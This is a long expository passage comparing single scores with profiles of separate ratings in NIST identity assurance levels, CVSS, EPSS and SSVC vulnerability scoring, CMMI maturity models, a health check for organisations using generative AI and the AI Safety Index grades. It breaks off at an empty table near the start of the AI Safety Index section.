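The health tracker example comes from *Special Publication 800-63-3* (Grassi, Garcia and Fenton, 2017), the revision of NIST's guidelines that abolished the single level. According to NIST, an earlier draft rated identity checks and logins separately but still mapped them to an overall level. The final version replaced that level with three separate scales, for identity checks, logins and federation. In federation, one organisation passes a login to another, for example when a benefits website lets people sign in with an account they hold elsewhere.

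| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) | Federation (FAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | One factor | The organisation that checked the login signs a message confirming it |
| 2 | Remote or in person | Two factors | It also encrypts the message so that only the receiving service can read it |
| 3 | In person | Two factors, with a hardware device and protection against fake login pages | The user must also prove possession of a secret key |

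The health tracker could now have IAL1 with AAL2 or AAL3. Grassi and colleagues also assign separate levels to a website that stores CVs for job applicants. The employer will have to check the identity of anyone it hires, but the website doesn't need to, and it would collect unnecessary personal information if it did. The site still needs AAL2, because applicants can return and read what they submitted.

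One reason for the change was that a single level could force agencies to buy more protection than they needed. Another was privacy, since agencies could now require strong logins without identifying their users. The market had also changed, with separate companies selling identity checks and login systems.

The two main scales are partly linked. Any service that makes personal data accessible needs at least AAL2, and so does any service at IAL2 or IAL3. That leaves seven of the nine possible pairs of levels. In three cases, two of these pairs can't be ranked against each other, such as IAL1 with AAL3 and IAL2 with AAL2, so a single scale could not have replaced the two.

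A profile that matches or exceeds another on every level may still be no better if the service doesn't need the extra assurance. Grassi and colleagues warn against considering a service with IAL1 and AAL2 less secure than one with IAL2 and AAL2, because the extra identity check may add nothing to security. The check also leaves the agency holding personal information that a thief could steal.

### How an agency chooses under the 2025 rules

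NIST (2025) released the fourth revision in July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 comments. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* sets out five steps:

1. The agency describes the service and its groups of users. A tax website might have citizens, tax preparers and administrators.
2. For each group, it rates the harm an intruder could do as low, moderate or high in several categories, then combines these ratings into one impact level.
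3. The impact level determines the initial IAL, AAL and FAL. Low impact generally leads to level 1, moderate to level 2 and high to level 3, though a high-impact service may use FAL2.
4. The agency considers how the resulting controls would affect privacy, ease of use and resistance to current threats. It may then change the levels or substitute other controls, and must document its reasons.
5. It monitors the results and makes improvements.

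The second step brings back a single level, but only as a starting point. A draft of this revision, hosted by OpenID Foundation Japan, still had agencies evaluate each of the three levels separately. Each agency must document its rule for combining the harm ratings and apply it consistently, but it chooses the rule itself, so two agencies could give the same service different levels.

Exceptions deal with the most obvious mismatches. The health tracker's moderate impact calls for level 2 throughout, but a service that doesn't need verified personal details can skip identity proofing. Less obvious cases depend on the fourth step. Suppose a service pays a large grant once, and the account then shows only the payment date. An impostor who enrols under a false name gets the money, but someone who later breaks into the account learns very little. The combined impact level would require both a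 strict identity check and a strict login, and the agency would have to notice that the login could be weaker.

NIST's *Introduction* defends levels as a starting point and a common structure for organisations that have to work together, but says designing levels that cover every risk is impractical. The revision also changed IAL1, which meant no identity check in 2017 and now means a limited one. A service without a check now has no IAL, so anyone who sees "IAL1" on an old document needs to know which edition it refers to.

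### Vectors of trust

Richer and Johansson's proposal, published as the internet standard RFC 8485, went further than NIST. It describes a login with a string such as "P1.Cc.Cd.Aa". P stands for identity proofing, C for the kind of credential, M for how the provider manages it, and A for how securely the provider passes the login on. A string that leaves out a component makes no claim about that component. A string can also include several values of the same component, so "Cc.Cd" means that the user logged in with both credentials.

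The standard recommends digits for components with a natural order and letters for those without one. Identity checks can usually be ranked, but credentials often can't. Even with digits, a service must not assume that 2 is better than 1 unless the rules defining those values rank them that way. Richer and Johansson wanted something more informative than one level but simpler than a full record of how a provider had checked each detail. They also expected some providers to translate vectors back into levels for services that didn't need the extra information.

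At least three large public sign-in systems have used vectors. GOV.UK One Login, the British government's shared system, lets a service request two-factor login without an identity check. *Choose the level of authentication for your service* makes two factors the default, and *Choose the level of identity confidence for your service* makes identity checks optional, so the default is the combination that the health tracker needs.

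NHS login's *Introduction to Vectors of Trust* lists vectors for health services in England, but these cover only three pairs of ratings: low verification with low authentication, medium verification with high authentication, and high with high. The health tracker's combination is missing. Neither rating ever falls as the other rises, so a single three-level scale could have expressed the same choices.

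The same is true of One Login. Its four options form a ladder: a password alone, two factors alone, two factors with low identity confidence, and two factors with medium identity confidence. The 2003 scheme could therefore have accommodated the health tracker by adding a level with a strong login and no identity check. It would still have been a poor fit for services that needed a strict identity check but only a moderately strong login.

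Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in system, used vectors in a pilot of biometric checks, and its developers drafted documentation for them under the title *WIP*. By July 2024 they had started work on replacing the public interface, according to *Add flexible biometric proofing service selection (OIDC)* (lmgeorge, 2024). The team closed that change without adopting it, but later work on the code treated the vector interface as deprecated. IANA's registry, *Vectors of Trust (VoT)* (2018), contains only the four original components and dates from the month the standard came out. Organisations can use vectors without registering anything, so the registry doesn't measure use, but it suggests few people wanted to extend the scheme.

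### One scale in Europe

The European Union kept a single scale. Under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (European Parliament and Council, 2014), known as eIDAS, a country that wants other members to recognise its electronic identity scheme must state whether the scheme's assurance is low, substantial or high. The European Commission wanted countries to understand the levels in the same way and to be able to map their national levels to them. A public body that requires "substantial" must accept a recognised foreign scheme at "substantial" or "high".

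A computer could check two ratings almost as easily as one, but governments would have had the harder task of agreeing on how to match a second set of national levels. One scale was a sensible choice for a system whose main purpose is to let people prove their identity abroad.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* sets separate requirements for enrolling users, managing credentials, logging in and running the organisation. A scheme has to meet all the requirements for a level, so its weakest part limits the level it can reach, and the label doesn't show which part that was.

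The European levels all express confidence in a claimed identity, so none of them covers a strong login that isn't tied to a name. A European health tracker could run its own login outside the scheme, or accept a pseudonym from a provider that knows the user's real name. The second option hides the name from the tracker but not from the provider. No study seems to have measured how often this limitation causes a problem.

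### Whether agencies use the freedom

Grassi and colleagues expected many systems to have the same number on all three scales. Nobody appears to have published a count of the levels agencies choose. The 2025 rules make matching levels more likely, because agencies start from one impact level and have to justify any departure from it. Matching levels can be right, though, since a service that pays benefits may well need strong checks of both kinds.

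Login.gov uses this separation. It requires multi-factor login but checks people's identities only when they first use a service that needs more certainty, such as the tax authority's, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition*. Under the old levels, all users with a two-factor login at Level 3 would have needed an identity check.

Agencies can also buy the parts separately. The certification body Kantara now has criteria for identity proofing alone under the fourth revision, and Login.gov awarded a five-year, $163 million order for remote identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *Xcelerate and Socure win $163M Login.gov identity proofing contract*. Neither example shows that buying the parts separately is cheaper or stops more fraud.

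Separate levels did not prevent a serious false claim. According to BTW Media's account of a 2023 report by the inspector general of the agency that runs Login.gov, Login.gov sold its service to other agencies as IAL2 and billed them more than $10 million, but had never included the physical or biometric comparison that IAL2 required. The separate rating made the fault easier to locate, because the missing part was in the identity check and not the login. Login.gov obtained IAL2 certification in October 2024.

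Some of the worst problems for users arose within a single dimension. During the COVID-19 pandemic, state agencies quickly adopted ID.me, a commercial system that purportedly met IAL2. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that people claiming unemployment benefits had to upload documents and take selfies for facial recognition, or wait for hours online. A separate login level couldn't have helped them, because the agencies needed to know who was claiming. A stricter identity check can keep out both impostors and people entitled to the money, and the IAL doesn't measure how many of each are kept out. To address this, the fourth revision recommends that agencies track how many people pass, fail or abandon the check, along with the rate of fraud.

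Even a well-chosen profile may not reach the service that needs it. A developer complained on GitHub that Login.gov enforced the authentication level an application requested but, under one common protocol, reported back only the identity level. The application therefore could not confirm from the response that the login had met the requested authentication level.

Outsiders could have studied agencies' choices more easily under the old scheme, because Bolten required every agency to make its chosen level public. The 2025 rules instead have agencies record their levels in a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement, which NIST suggests they file with the system's security paperwork.

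## Severity scores for software vulnerabilities

Security teams have long rated software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is run by FIRST, an international association of such teams. A flaw's ratings on several dimensions are published as a "vector", similar to the string of ratings that vectors of trust use to describe a login, and combined into a severity score from 0 to 10. Anyone who has the score can usually look up the vector too, so CVSS is a good test of whether people use a profile of separate ratings when they are also given a single number.

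### Two flaws that score 7.5

Version 3.1 of CVSS, from 2019, has eight basic ratings. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as none, low or high. The last, scope, records whether the damage can spread beyond the part of the system that has the flaw.

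Suppose a web server has two flaws. Anyone on the internet can exploit either one easily, without an account or a user's help. The leak exposes all the data on the server but never interrupts the service. The outage stops the service but exposes nothing. Their vectors are:

- Leak: AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N
- Outage: AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:N/A:H

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula, which replaces each rating with a weight. For an attack over the network the weight is 0.85, for low complexity 0.77, for no privileges 0.85 and for no user action 0.85. High harm has a weight of 0.56 and no harm 0. If the damage can't spread, the calculation for the leak is:

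Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] = 6.42 × [1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1)] = 3.595

The sum is 7.482, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. CVSS also caps scores at 10 and gives 0 to any flaw that does no harm. The outage has its 0.56 under availability instead of confidentiality, but the product is the same, so the outage also scores 7.5. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control of the server scores 7.5 too, if the attack is complex and a user has to click on something.

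A law firm would worry more about the leak, and an ambulance dispatcher about the outage. CVSS allows for this with optional "environmental" ratings. If the law firm rates confidentiality as highly important and availability as unimportant, the leak rises to 9.3 and the outage falls to 5.7. But each organisation has to set these ratings for its own systems, and public databases normally give only the base score.

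The eight ratings allow 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,592 vectors but only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. On average, about 26 vectors share each score, with more in the middle of the scale. Aitel (2019) criticizes this loss of information in a mailing-list post titled *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. The criticism is a little unfair, since the vector is available to anyone who wants the individual ratings.

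### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

*Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) continued a line of criticism from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The group mainly objects that the formula does arithmetic on ordinal ratings without justifying the numbers it assigns to them. It scores "high" harm as 0.56 and "low" harm as 0.22, but the ratings only establish that high is worse than low.

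The choice of weights can change which flaw ranks higher. A flaw that is as easy to exploit as the leak but does low harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 7.3, just below the leak. If the designers had set the weight for "low" at 0.25 instead of 0.22, this flaw would score 7.6 and rank above the leak.

The defence of the CVSS weights is that they were fitted to expert judgement and never meant as measurements. According to *Understanding CVSS v3.1*, the group that maintains CVSS first sorted real flaws into severity categories, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results matched those categories.

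Spring also co-authored a NIST study that tested how well the equation's scores matched expert opinion. NIST (2022) acknowledged that the equation has features that are "both unintuitive and unjustified" by the specification, but reasoned that users could treat it as an opaque box if the scores did match. A draft of the study, *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, compared the scores with the closest set that fully agreed with the experts' judgements. The average gap was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40.

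This answers the complaint about arithmetic reasonably well. The gaps are small, though a flaw that scores 7.2 might belong at 6.8, on the other side of a common cut-off. But the experts were the maintainers of CVSS, so the study shows that the formula reproduces their opinions. It doesn't show whether those opinions predict damage.

According to *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023), the Carnegie Mellon group also argued that companies often treat the base score as a measure of risk, when it measures only severity. Unlike a risk matrix, which includes an estimate of frequency, the base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The group added that CVSS had no rating for danger to human life, which matters for a flaw in a medical device.

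### Version 4.0

FIRST replaced the formula in version 4.0, released in 2023. Including optional ratings, the new version allows about 15 million vectors. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the designers sorted these into 270 groups, asked experts to compare vectors representing the groups, and calculated a ranking from least to most severe. They then spread the groups over the scale from 0 to 10.

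*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which applies CVSS to add-ons for AI agents, describes how a program scores a flaw. The program finds the flaw's group, looks up the group's score and subtracts a small correction if the flaw is milder than the worst one in the group.

Expert comparisons are a better basis for ranking vulnerabilities than unexplained weights. Scoring still involves some arithmetic on ordinal ratings, because the correction depends on how many steps separate a vulnerability from the worst in its group. But this arithmetic can now change a score only slightly.

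Version 4.0 also partly addresses the objection about danger to human life by adding optional safety ratings, which don't affect the base score. But very different flaws can still get the same score. The leak and the outage fall into the same group and get the same correction, so they tie again, at 8.7. The method also relies on experts being able to put all the groups in order. *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021) reports an earlier trial of this kind of method, using the 65 most common version 3 vectors. Combining three sets of comparisons from a single expert did not produce a complete order.

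*CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, keeps the groups in version 4.0 but omits the numerical score. It implements the standard as a set of decision tables that end in a rating such as "High".

### Which flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, and no organisation can fix everything at once. FIRST therefore also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimates daily, using data such as whether attack code is public, which company made the software, and the separate ratings in the CVSS vector.

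Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested the third version of EPSS on the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022. They compared the scores from December 1, 2022 with the almost 8,000 flaws that attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. For a given strategy of choosing which flaws to fix, effort is the share of all flaws it would fix, coverage is the share of exploited flaws it would fix, and efficiency is the share of its fixes that would go to exploited flaws.

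| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or above | 58.1% | 82.1% | About 6% |
| EPSS 0.088 or above | 7.3% | 82% | Just under half |
| CVSS 9.1 or above | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, with the same effort | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |

(The efficiency figures in the first two rows are calculated from the number of exploited flaws.)

EPSS required about an eighth of the work for the same coverage. CVSS was only slightly more efficient than fixing flaws at random, which would have had an efficiency of about 4%. Raising the CVSS cut-off from 7 to 9.1 reduced coverage by more than half and barely improved efficiency. Efficiency was low outside that month too. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) had put it at 5–7% for flaws scoring 7 or above.

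The comparison favours EPSS in some ways. Its developers ran the test, and they counted attempted attacks that network sensors recognised, whether or not the attacks succeeded. This is the same kind of event the model was trained to predict. The sensors are less likely to detect attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. CVSS isn't designed to predict attacks. Even so, this is a fair test of using a CVSS cut-off to decide what to fix first.

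Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) assessed EPSS much less favourably in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They examined 1,226 flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score before then.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A flaw with a 10% chance of attack within a month is already far more dangerous than most, and Jacobs and colleagues got their 82% coverage with a cut-off of 0.088. A cut-off of 0.5 is too high to catch most exploited flaws. The missing scores are a more serious problem, although attackers probably used some of those flaws before they were published, when the flaws had no CVSS score either.

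Koscinski and colleagues also compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. CVSS gave a score of 7 or higher to 12 of the 13 flaws that attackers were known to have used, but it also scored more than half of the 600 flaws that high. Selecting the top 20 flaws by CVSS score would have returned 198, because 178 others had the same score as the twentieth.

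EPSS has the opposite weakness from CVSS, because it leaves out harm. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) compares scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. Substation equipment gets very low EPSS scores because criminals can rarely make money from attacking it, but a state may attack it to cut off a city's electricity. An organisation that replaced CVSS with EPSS would therefore be measuring the likelihood of exploitation instead of the harm.

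### From a profile to a deadline

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon researchers introduced in 2019, replaces the score with a decision tree. An assessor answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers determine what action to take. Software makers and their customers can use different trees because they make different decisions. The tree that CISA (2022) adopted covers exploitation, technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, and the importance of the system to the organisation and to public well-being. It has four outcomes, from "Track" (fix on the usual schedule) to "Act" (fix as soon as possible).

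In June 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to use a simpler decision tree with four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. The table applies the tree to the outage. Attackers can probably automate the attack, because it works over the network without an account or a user's help. The impact is partial, because crashing a server gives an attacker only limited control over it.

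| Where the outage flaw is | Known attacks | Exposed to the internet | Automatable | Impact | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal server | No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| Public website | No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Public website, after attacks begin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |

The CVSS base score is 7.5 in every row. The tree also separates the outage from the leak. Exposing all the information on a system counts as total impact, so before any attacks, an agency has 3 days to fix the leak on a public website and 14 days to fix the outage. Once attacks begin, both have a 3-day deadline, but for the leak the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

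This decision tree is still an aggregation rule that sorts 16 profiles into five ordered outcomes, but it can express priorities that no weighted sum can. If a flaw's only aggravating feature is exposure to the internet, the deadline is 60 days, whereas a flaw with only total impact can wait for the next major upgrade, so exposure counts for more. Among flaws that attackers are already exploiting by automated means, total impact counts for more. An exposed flaw with partial impact has a 3-day deadline, while an unexposed flaw with total impact has the same deadline and also requires a search for intruders. A weighted sum has fixed weights, so exposure could not count for more than impact in one case and less in the other.

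The reversal makes sense because a search for intruders is most useful where an intruder could have taken over the whole system. But the table as a whole depends on CISA's judgement, just as the weights in CVSS depended on the judgement of its maintainers.

The 2026 tree also drops the question of what a system is for, so a public server that handles benefit payments gets the same deadline as one that hosts old newsletters. This loses information, but the question was hard to apply. When Koscinski and colleagues scored their 600 flaws with the older tree, the results depended heavily on whether they assumed low, medium or high importance.

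Most agencies would need far too long to answer all four questions about every flaw. According to CISA's order *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes the answers to three of them for every listed flaw, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. CISA found that 1% of agencies' flaws needed fixing within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. These figures measure effort. Coverage is still unknown because agencies don't have to start meeting the deadlines until December 7, 2026.

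Cybersecurity Dive doubts that all agencies can meet the deadlines. Many have small security teams and incomplete records of their own equipment, and software makers sometimes need more than three days to produce a patch. CISA plans to reassess the deadlines every year.

### Why organisations use the score alone

Some organisations have to prioritise flaws by severity because a rule ties their deadlines to it. A 2019 CISA directive, which the new order replaces, gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. In 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* noted that the base score doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw, and ordered agencies to fix those that attackers were known to be using.

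An auditor can easily check compliance with a CVSS cut-off, because base scores rarely change. EPSS scores change often. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study in which an average of 677 flaws a day got a new score, so a company could pass an audit on Monday and fail it on Tuesday without changing anything on its computers. A contract could avoid this by fixing the date of the scores, but the scores would then not reflect new attacks, which are the main reason to use EPSS.

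Security software also encourages people to use the score. Scanners can list thousands of flaws in one company's systems, and few people will read thousands of vectors to decide what to fix first. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open flaws each month. Such a company has to choose among its flaws, and the CVSS score is free and already in its software. Without it, many companies would probably use another number or a short list of outcomes rather than read each profile carefully.

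### Scoring in 2026

Until April 15, 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, tried to rate every published flaw itself. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST processed almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, a record, but still fell behind. It now prioritises certain categories of flaw and has taken most of its backlog off the schedule. It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that registered a flaw has already scored it.

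More than 450 organisations can register flaws, including software makers, researchers and companies that pay for bug reports, and they don't all rate them the same way. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 flaws rated by both the NVD and the organisation that registered them. For 194 of the 266 organisations in the comparison (73%), the median flaw had at least one rating that differed from the NVD's.

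A change in one rating can determine whether a company fixes a vulnerability. If whoever registers the leak decides that an attack requires a user to click on something, the weight for user action falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls from 7.5 to 6.5. A company that fixes everything at 7 or above would then not fix the leak. Someone who read the vector would at least see which rating lowered the score.

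A single organisation or person can also rate flaws inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues found flaws that Microsoft had described in identical words but rated differently, from medium to critical. Wunder and colleagues' survey of 196 professional users found that people sometimes rated the same flaw differently at different times. Some disagreement is legitimate, since a software maker may know details that the NVD's analysts don't. Zhang and colleagues report that consistency has improved since 2025, and the group that maintains CVSS is expanding its guidance on the ratings that cause disputes.

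In September 2026, Hellsten and colleagues still described version 3.1 as the most widely accepted, so most users continue to rely on the formula that FIRST replaced with version 4.0 three years ago.

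## Maturity models for organisations

Unlike a CVSS score, which rates a flaw in a product, a maturity model rates how the organisation that makes or runs the product plans, checks and improves its work. The best-known example is Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed with sponsorship from the US Department of Defense. CMMI is a useful case because its designers offered ratings both as a single level and as a profile.

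### One company rated both ways

The 2010 edition, *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, divides the work of developing a product into 22 process areas, such as project planning and risk management. It sets no performance targets for the product. In the "continuous" version, an organisation gets a capability level in each area it chooses to work on:

- Level 0: it doesn't do the work, or does only part of it.
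- Level 1: it does the work.
- Level 2: it also plans, staffs and monitors the work according to a policy.
- Level 3: its projects adapt a standard process that the whole organisation shares.

In the "staged" version, the whole organisation gets one maturity level from 1 to 5, and each level after the first adds process areas.

Suppose a company writes software for hospital pumps and has the following ratings.

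| Process areas | Required from maturity level | Company's capability level |
|---|---|---|
| Six areas of basic management, such as project planning | 2 | 3 |
| Measurement and analysis | 2 | 1 |
| Eleven areas, including design, testing and training | 3 | 3 |
| Two areas of statistical management | 4 | 0 |
| Two areas of continuous improvement | 5 | 0 |

CMMI converts such a profile into a maturity level using a rule called equivalent staging. Maturity level 2 requires a capability level of at least 2 in all seven basic areas. Maturity level 3 requires capability level 3 in those seven and the next eleven. Maturity level 4 requires capability level 3 in 20 areas, and maturity level 5 requires it in 22.

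The pump company is therefore at maturity level 1, where CMMI describes processes as "usually ad hoc and chaotic". Its only weakness among the first 18 areas is measurement, because it collects data about its projects without much planning. If it raises measurement to capability level 2, it reaches maturity level 2, and raising measurement to capability level 3 takes it to maturity level 3. A rival with capability level 2 in the seven basic areas and 0 in everything else is already at maturity level 2, so it outranks the pump company even though the rival's design and testing are incomplete.

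Only 1 in 128 possible profiles gets above maturity level 1, because all seven basic areas must pass and each passes with two of its four possible ratings (½⁷ = 1/128). Real companies are not spread evenly over these profiles.

The designers defend the model by arguing that the areas depend on one another. A company with a good design process may abandon it under pressure if managers have committed to an unrealistic schedule. Many organisations also start collecting the detailed data required at level 4 too early, then can't interpret it because their projects measured things differently. This is a good reason not to skip basic management, but a weaker reason to put the pump company at level 1, since it isn't attempting statistical management. CMMI itself allows some improvements out of order. For example, organisations at level 1 often set up a group to improve their processes, which is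 a level 3 practice, to reach level 2.

### Why buyers wanted one level

Chrissis, Konrad and Shrum (2004) compare the two versions in *Understanding Model Representations and Levels* and suggest using both. The profile lets an organisation choose what to improve first and shows progress in each area. The single level offers a predefined path and a familiar way to compare organisations.

Buyers cared most about comparing organisations. The Department of Defense had to choose between contractors, and it often asked for level 3 on large programmes. A continuous profile was less useful for this because it covered only the areas an organisation had selected. Two bidders could submit ratings for different areas, each leaving out its own weaknesses. According to *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, equivalent staging exists because of this difficulty.

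A buyer could also have solved the problem by asking every bidder for a profile of the same areas, which would have shown that the pump company's main weakness was measurement. But the buyer would have had to read up to 22 ratings for each bidder, decide how much each one mattered, and perhaps defend that decision to a losing contractor, which is much harder than defending a requirement of "Level 3 or above".

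A supplier's level also may not apply to the division that does the buyer's work. An appraisal can cover a whole organisation, one division or a group of projects, so a "level 5 company" may have only one level 5 division.

### Whether higher maturity means better software

The main studies concern the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), the predecessor of CMMI. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, examined 30 software products from one large IT firm. Higher maturity was associated with better quality. The extra procedures added time and effort, but the better quality saved more of both.

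Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, examined 7,545 defects in an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code. The data cover twenty years, during which the firm that built the system rose from CMM level 1 to level 5. They estimated that the probability of a discovered defect being severe, meaning that it crashed the system or caused a problem such as data loss, fell significantly as the firm's level rose. The benefit was greater for large or complex software and smaller when the requirements were unclear, which makes sense because a disciplined process doesn't prevent a team from building the wrong thing.

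That study measures the mix of defects, which matters because a company can greatly reduce its total by removing mostly the less severe ones. In a separate case, Hewlett-Packard's own improvement programme cut the density of defects after release by a factor of 6 over nine years, but cut critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5. If the amount of code stayed the same, the share of defects that were severe more than doubled (6 ÷ 2.5 = 2.4).

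Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones is a poor way to find out whether maturity helps, because well-run companies can get certified more easily and would probably have had fewer defects anyway. Following one firm over time avoids this problem, but programming tools and staff experience probably also improved over those twenty years. A firm that worked on its processes for two decades may also have gained more than one seeking a certificate before a tender closes.

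These results support improving an organisation's processes, but they don't show that a single level is the best way to report the improvement. The ratings in a firm's profile would also rise as the firm moved from level 1 to level 5.

### Three ways to combine security ratings

Maturity models for cybersecurity use different aggregation rules, even though they cover many of the same practices.

| Scheme | What it rates | Overall result |
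|---|---|---|
| Essential Eight (Australia) | Eight protective measures, each from 0 to 3 | The level of the weakest measure |
| C2M2 (United States) | Ten domains, each from 0 to 3 | None |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (United States) | How rigorously an organisation manages security risk, from 1 to 4 | One tier, with a separate profile of results |

The Essential Eight include software updates, multi-factor login and backups. Each level above 0 is meant to counter a more capable kind of attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency behind the scheme, advises organisations to reach the same level on all eight measures before aiming for a higher one. An organisation with seven measures at level 3 and one at level 0 is at level 0 overall.

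Under the US Department of Energy's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), an electricity company can set a different target level for each domain, and reaching the highest level in every domain may not be worth the cost. Within a domain, however, the company has to carry out the practices at one level before it can claim the next, so its weakest practice still limits its level in that domain.

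NIST stated in its original 2014 framework that the tiers were not maturity levels, and encouraged organisations to move up only where this would reduce risk at a reasonable cost. People understandably treat them as maturity levels anyway, since the tiers run from "Partial" to "Adaptive" and NIST encouraged organisations in the lowest tier to consider leaving it.

Whether the weakest measure should decide the level depends on how an attack works. Suppose one defence stops 99% of attacks and another stops 50%. If they guard separate entrances, an attacker who knows this will choose the weaker one and succeed in half of all attempts. Improving the stronger defence won't help. If the attacker has to get past both, and they fail independently, the chance of success is 1% × 50% = 0.5%. Improving the stronger defence to 99.9% then cuts that chance to 0.05%, even though the weaker defence is unchanged.

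The Essential Eight contain both kinds of defence. An attacker can choose between an outdated program and a login that needs only a password, so the weaker of those two matters most. Allowing only approved programs to run is a further barrier once an attacker is inside, and backups limit the damage. The weakest-measure rule therefore overstates the risk, though it is useful for deciding where to spend money next. The case for CMMI's similar rule is weaker, because no attacker is looking for the pump company's worst process area. That rule rests on the claim that the areas depend on one another.

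### A health check for organisations that use AI

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a "health check" for organisations that use generative AI to build software or as part of their products. Two of the researchers had published a five-level maturity model the year before. They abandoned the single scale after the team interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and telecommunications.

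The health check rates eight dimensions from 1 to 5. Five concern the system: how much authority AI has, how the organisation checks the AI's work, how well it protects and tracks data, how well it isolates the AI from other components, and whether people can trace and understand what the system does. The other three concern governance, human oversight and whether staff keep the skills they need. Bosch and colleagues reject any overall score and write that higher levels are "not inherently better".

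They give ratings on the five system dimensions for two of the organisations.

| Dimension | Driver-assistance developer | Airline crew-planning company |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of AI | 2 | 2–3 |
| Checks on its work | 3, aiming for 5 | 3 |
| Data | 4 | 3 |
| Isolation | 3 | 2 |
| Traceability | 3 | 3 |

The profiles are similar, but the same rating for checks is adequate for the crew planner, which can measure the results of its schedules and correct mistakes, and inadequate for the car developer, which is aiming for no more than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Even a profile therefore needs some account of what the system is for.

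The claim that higher is not better suits some dimensions more than others. Giving AI more authority is plainly not an improvement in itself. But at level 1 for staff skills, an organisation is losing expertise and failing to train juniors, which is hard to call healthy anywhere. For human oversight, direct involvement peaks in the middle of the scale. At level 1 nobody systematically reviews the AI's output, at level 3 people review it before it takes effect, and at level 5 people set the goals and supervise very little.

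This matters because the model's central hypothesis compares levels across dimensions. Under this hypothesis, an organisation runs a serious risk if AI's authority exceeds the checks, data protection, isolation and oversight that support it, and wastes effort if these safeguards exceed the authority. But an organisation at level 5 for both authority and oversight could look well matched even if hardly anyone was monitoring the AI. Bosch and colleagues say that a start-up might reasonably combine level 4 authority with level 1 checks, which looks like the mismatch they warn about. They avoid a contradiction by letting the right match depend on context, but this makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They haven't yet tested the hypothesis, and some of the upper levels describe practices that none of the 18 interviewees reported.

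### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Anthropic received the highest overall score, a C+.

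Alibaba Cloud and xAI have overall scores only 0.22 apart on a scale that runs to 4.3, but their strengths are different.

| Domain | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|
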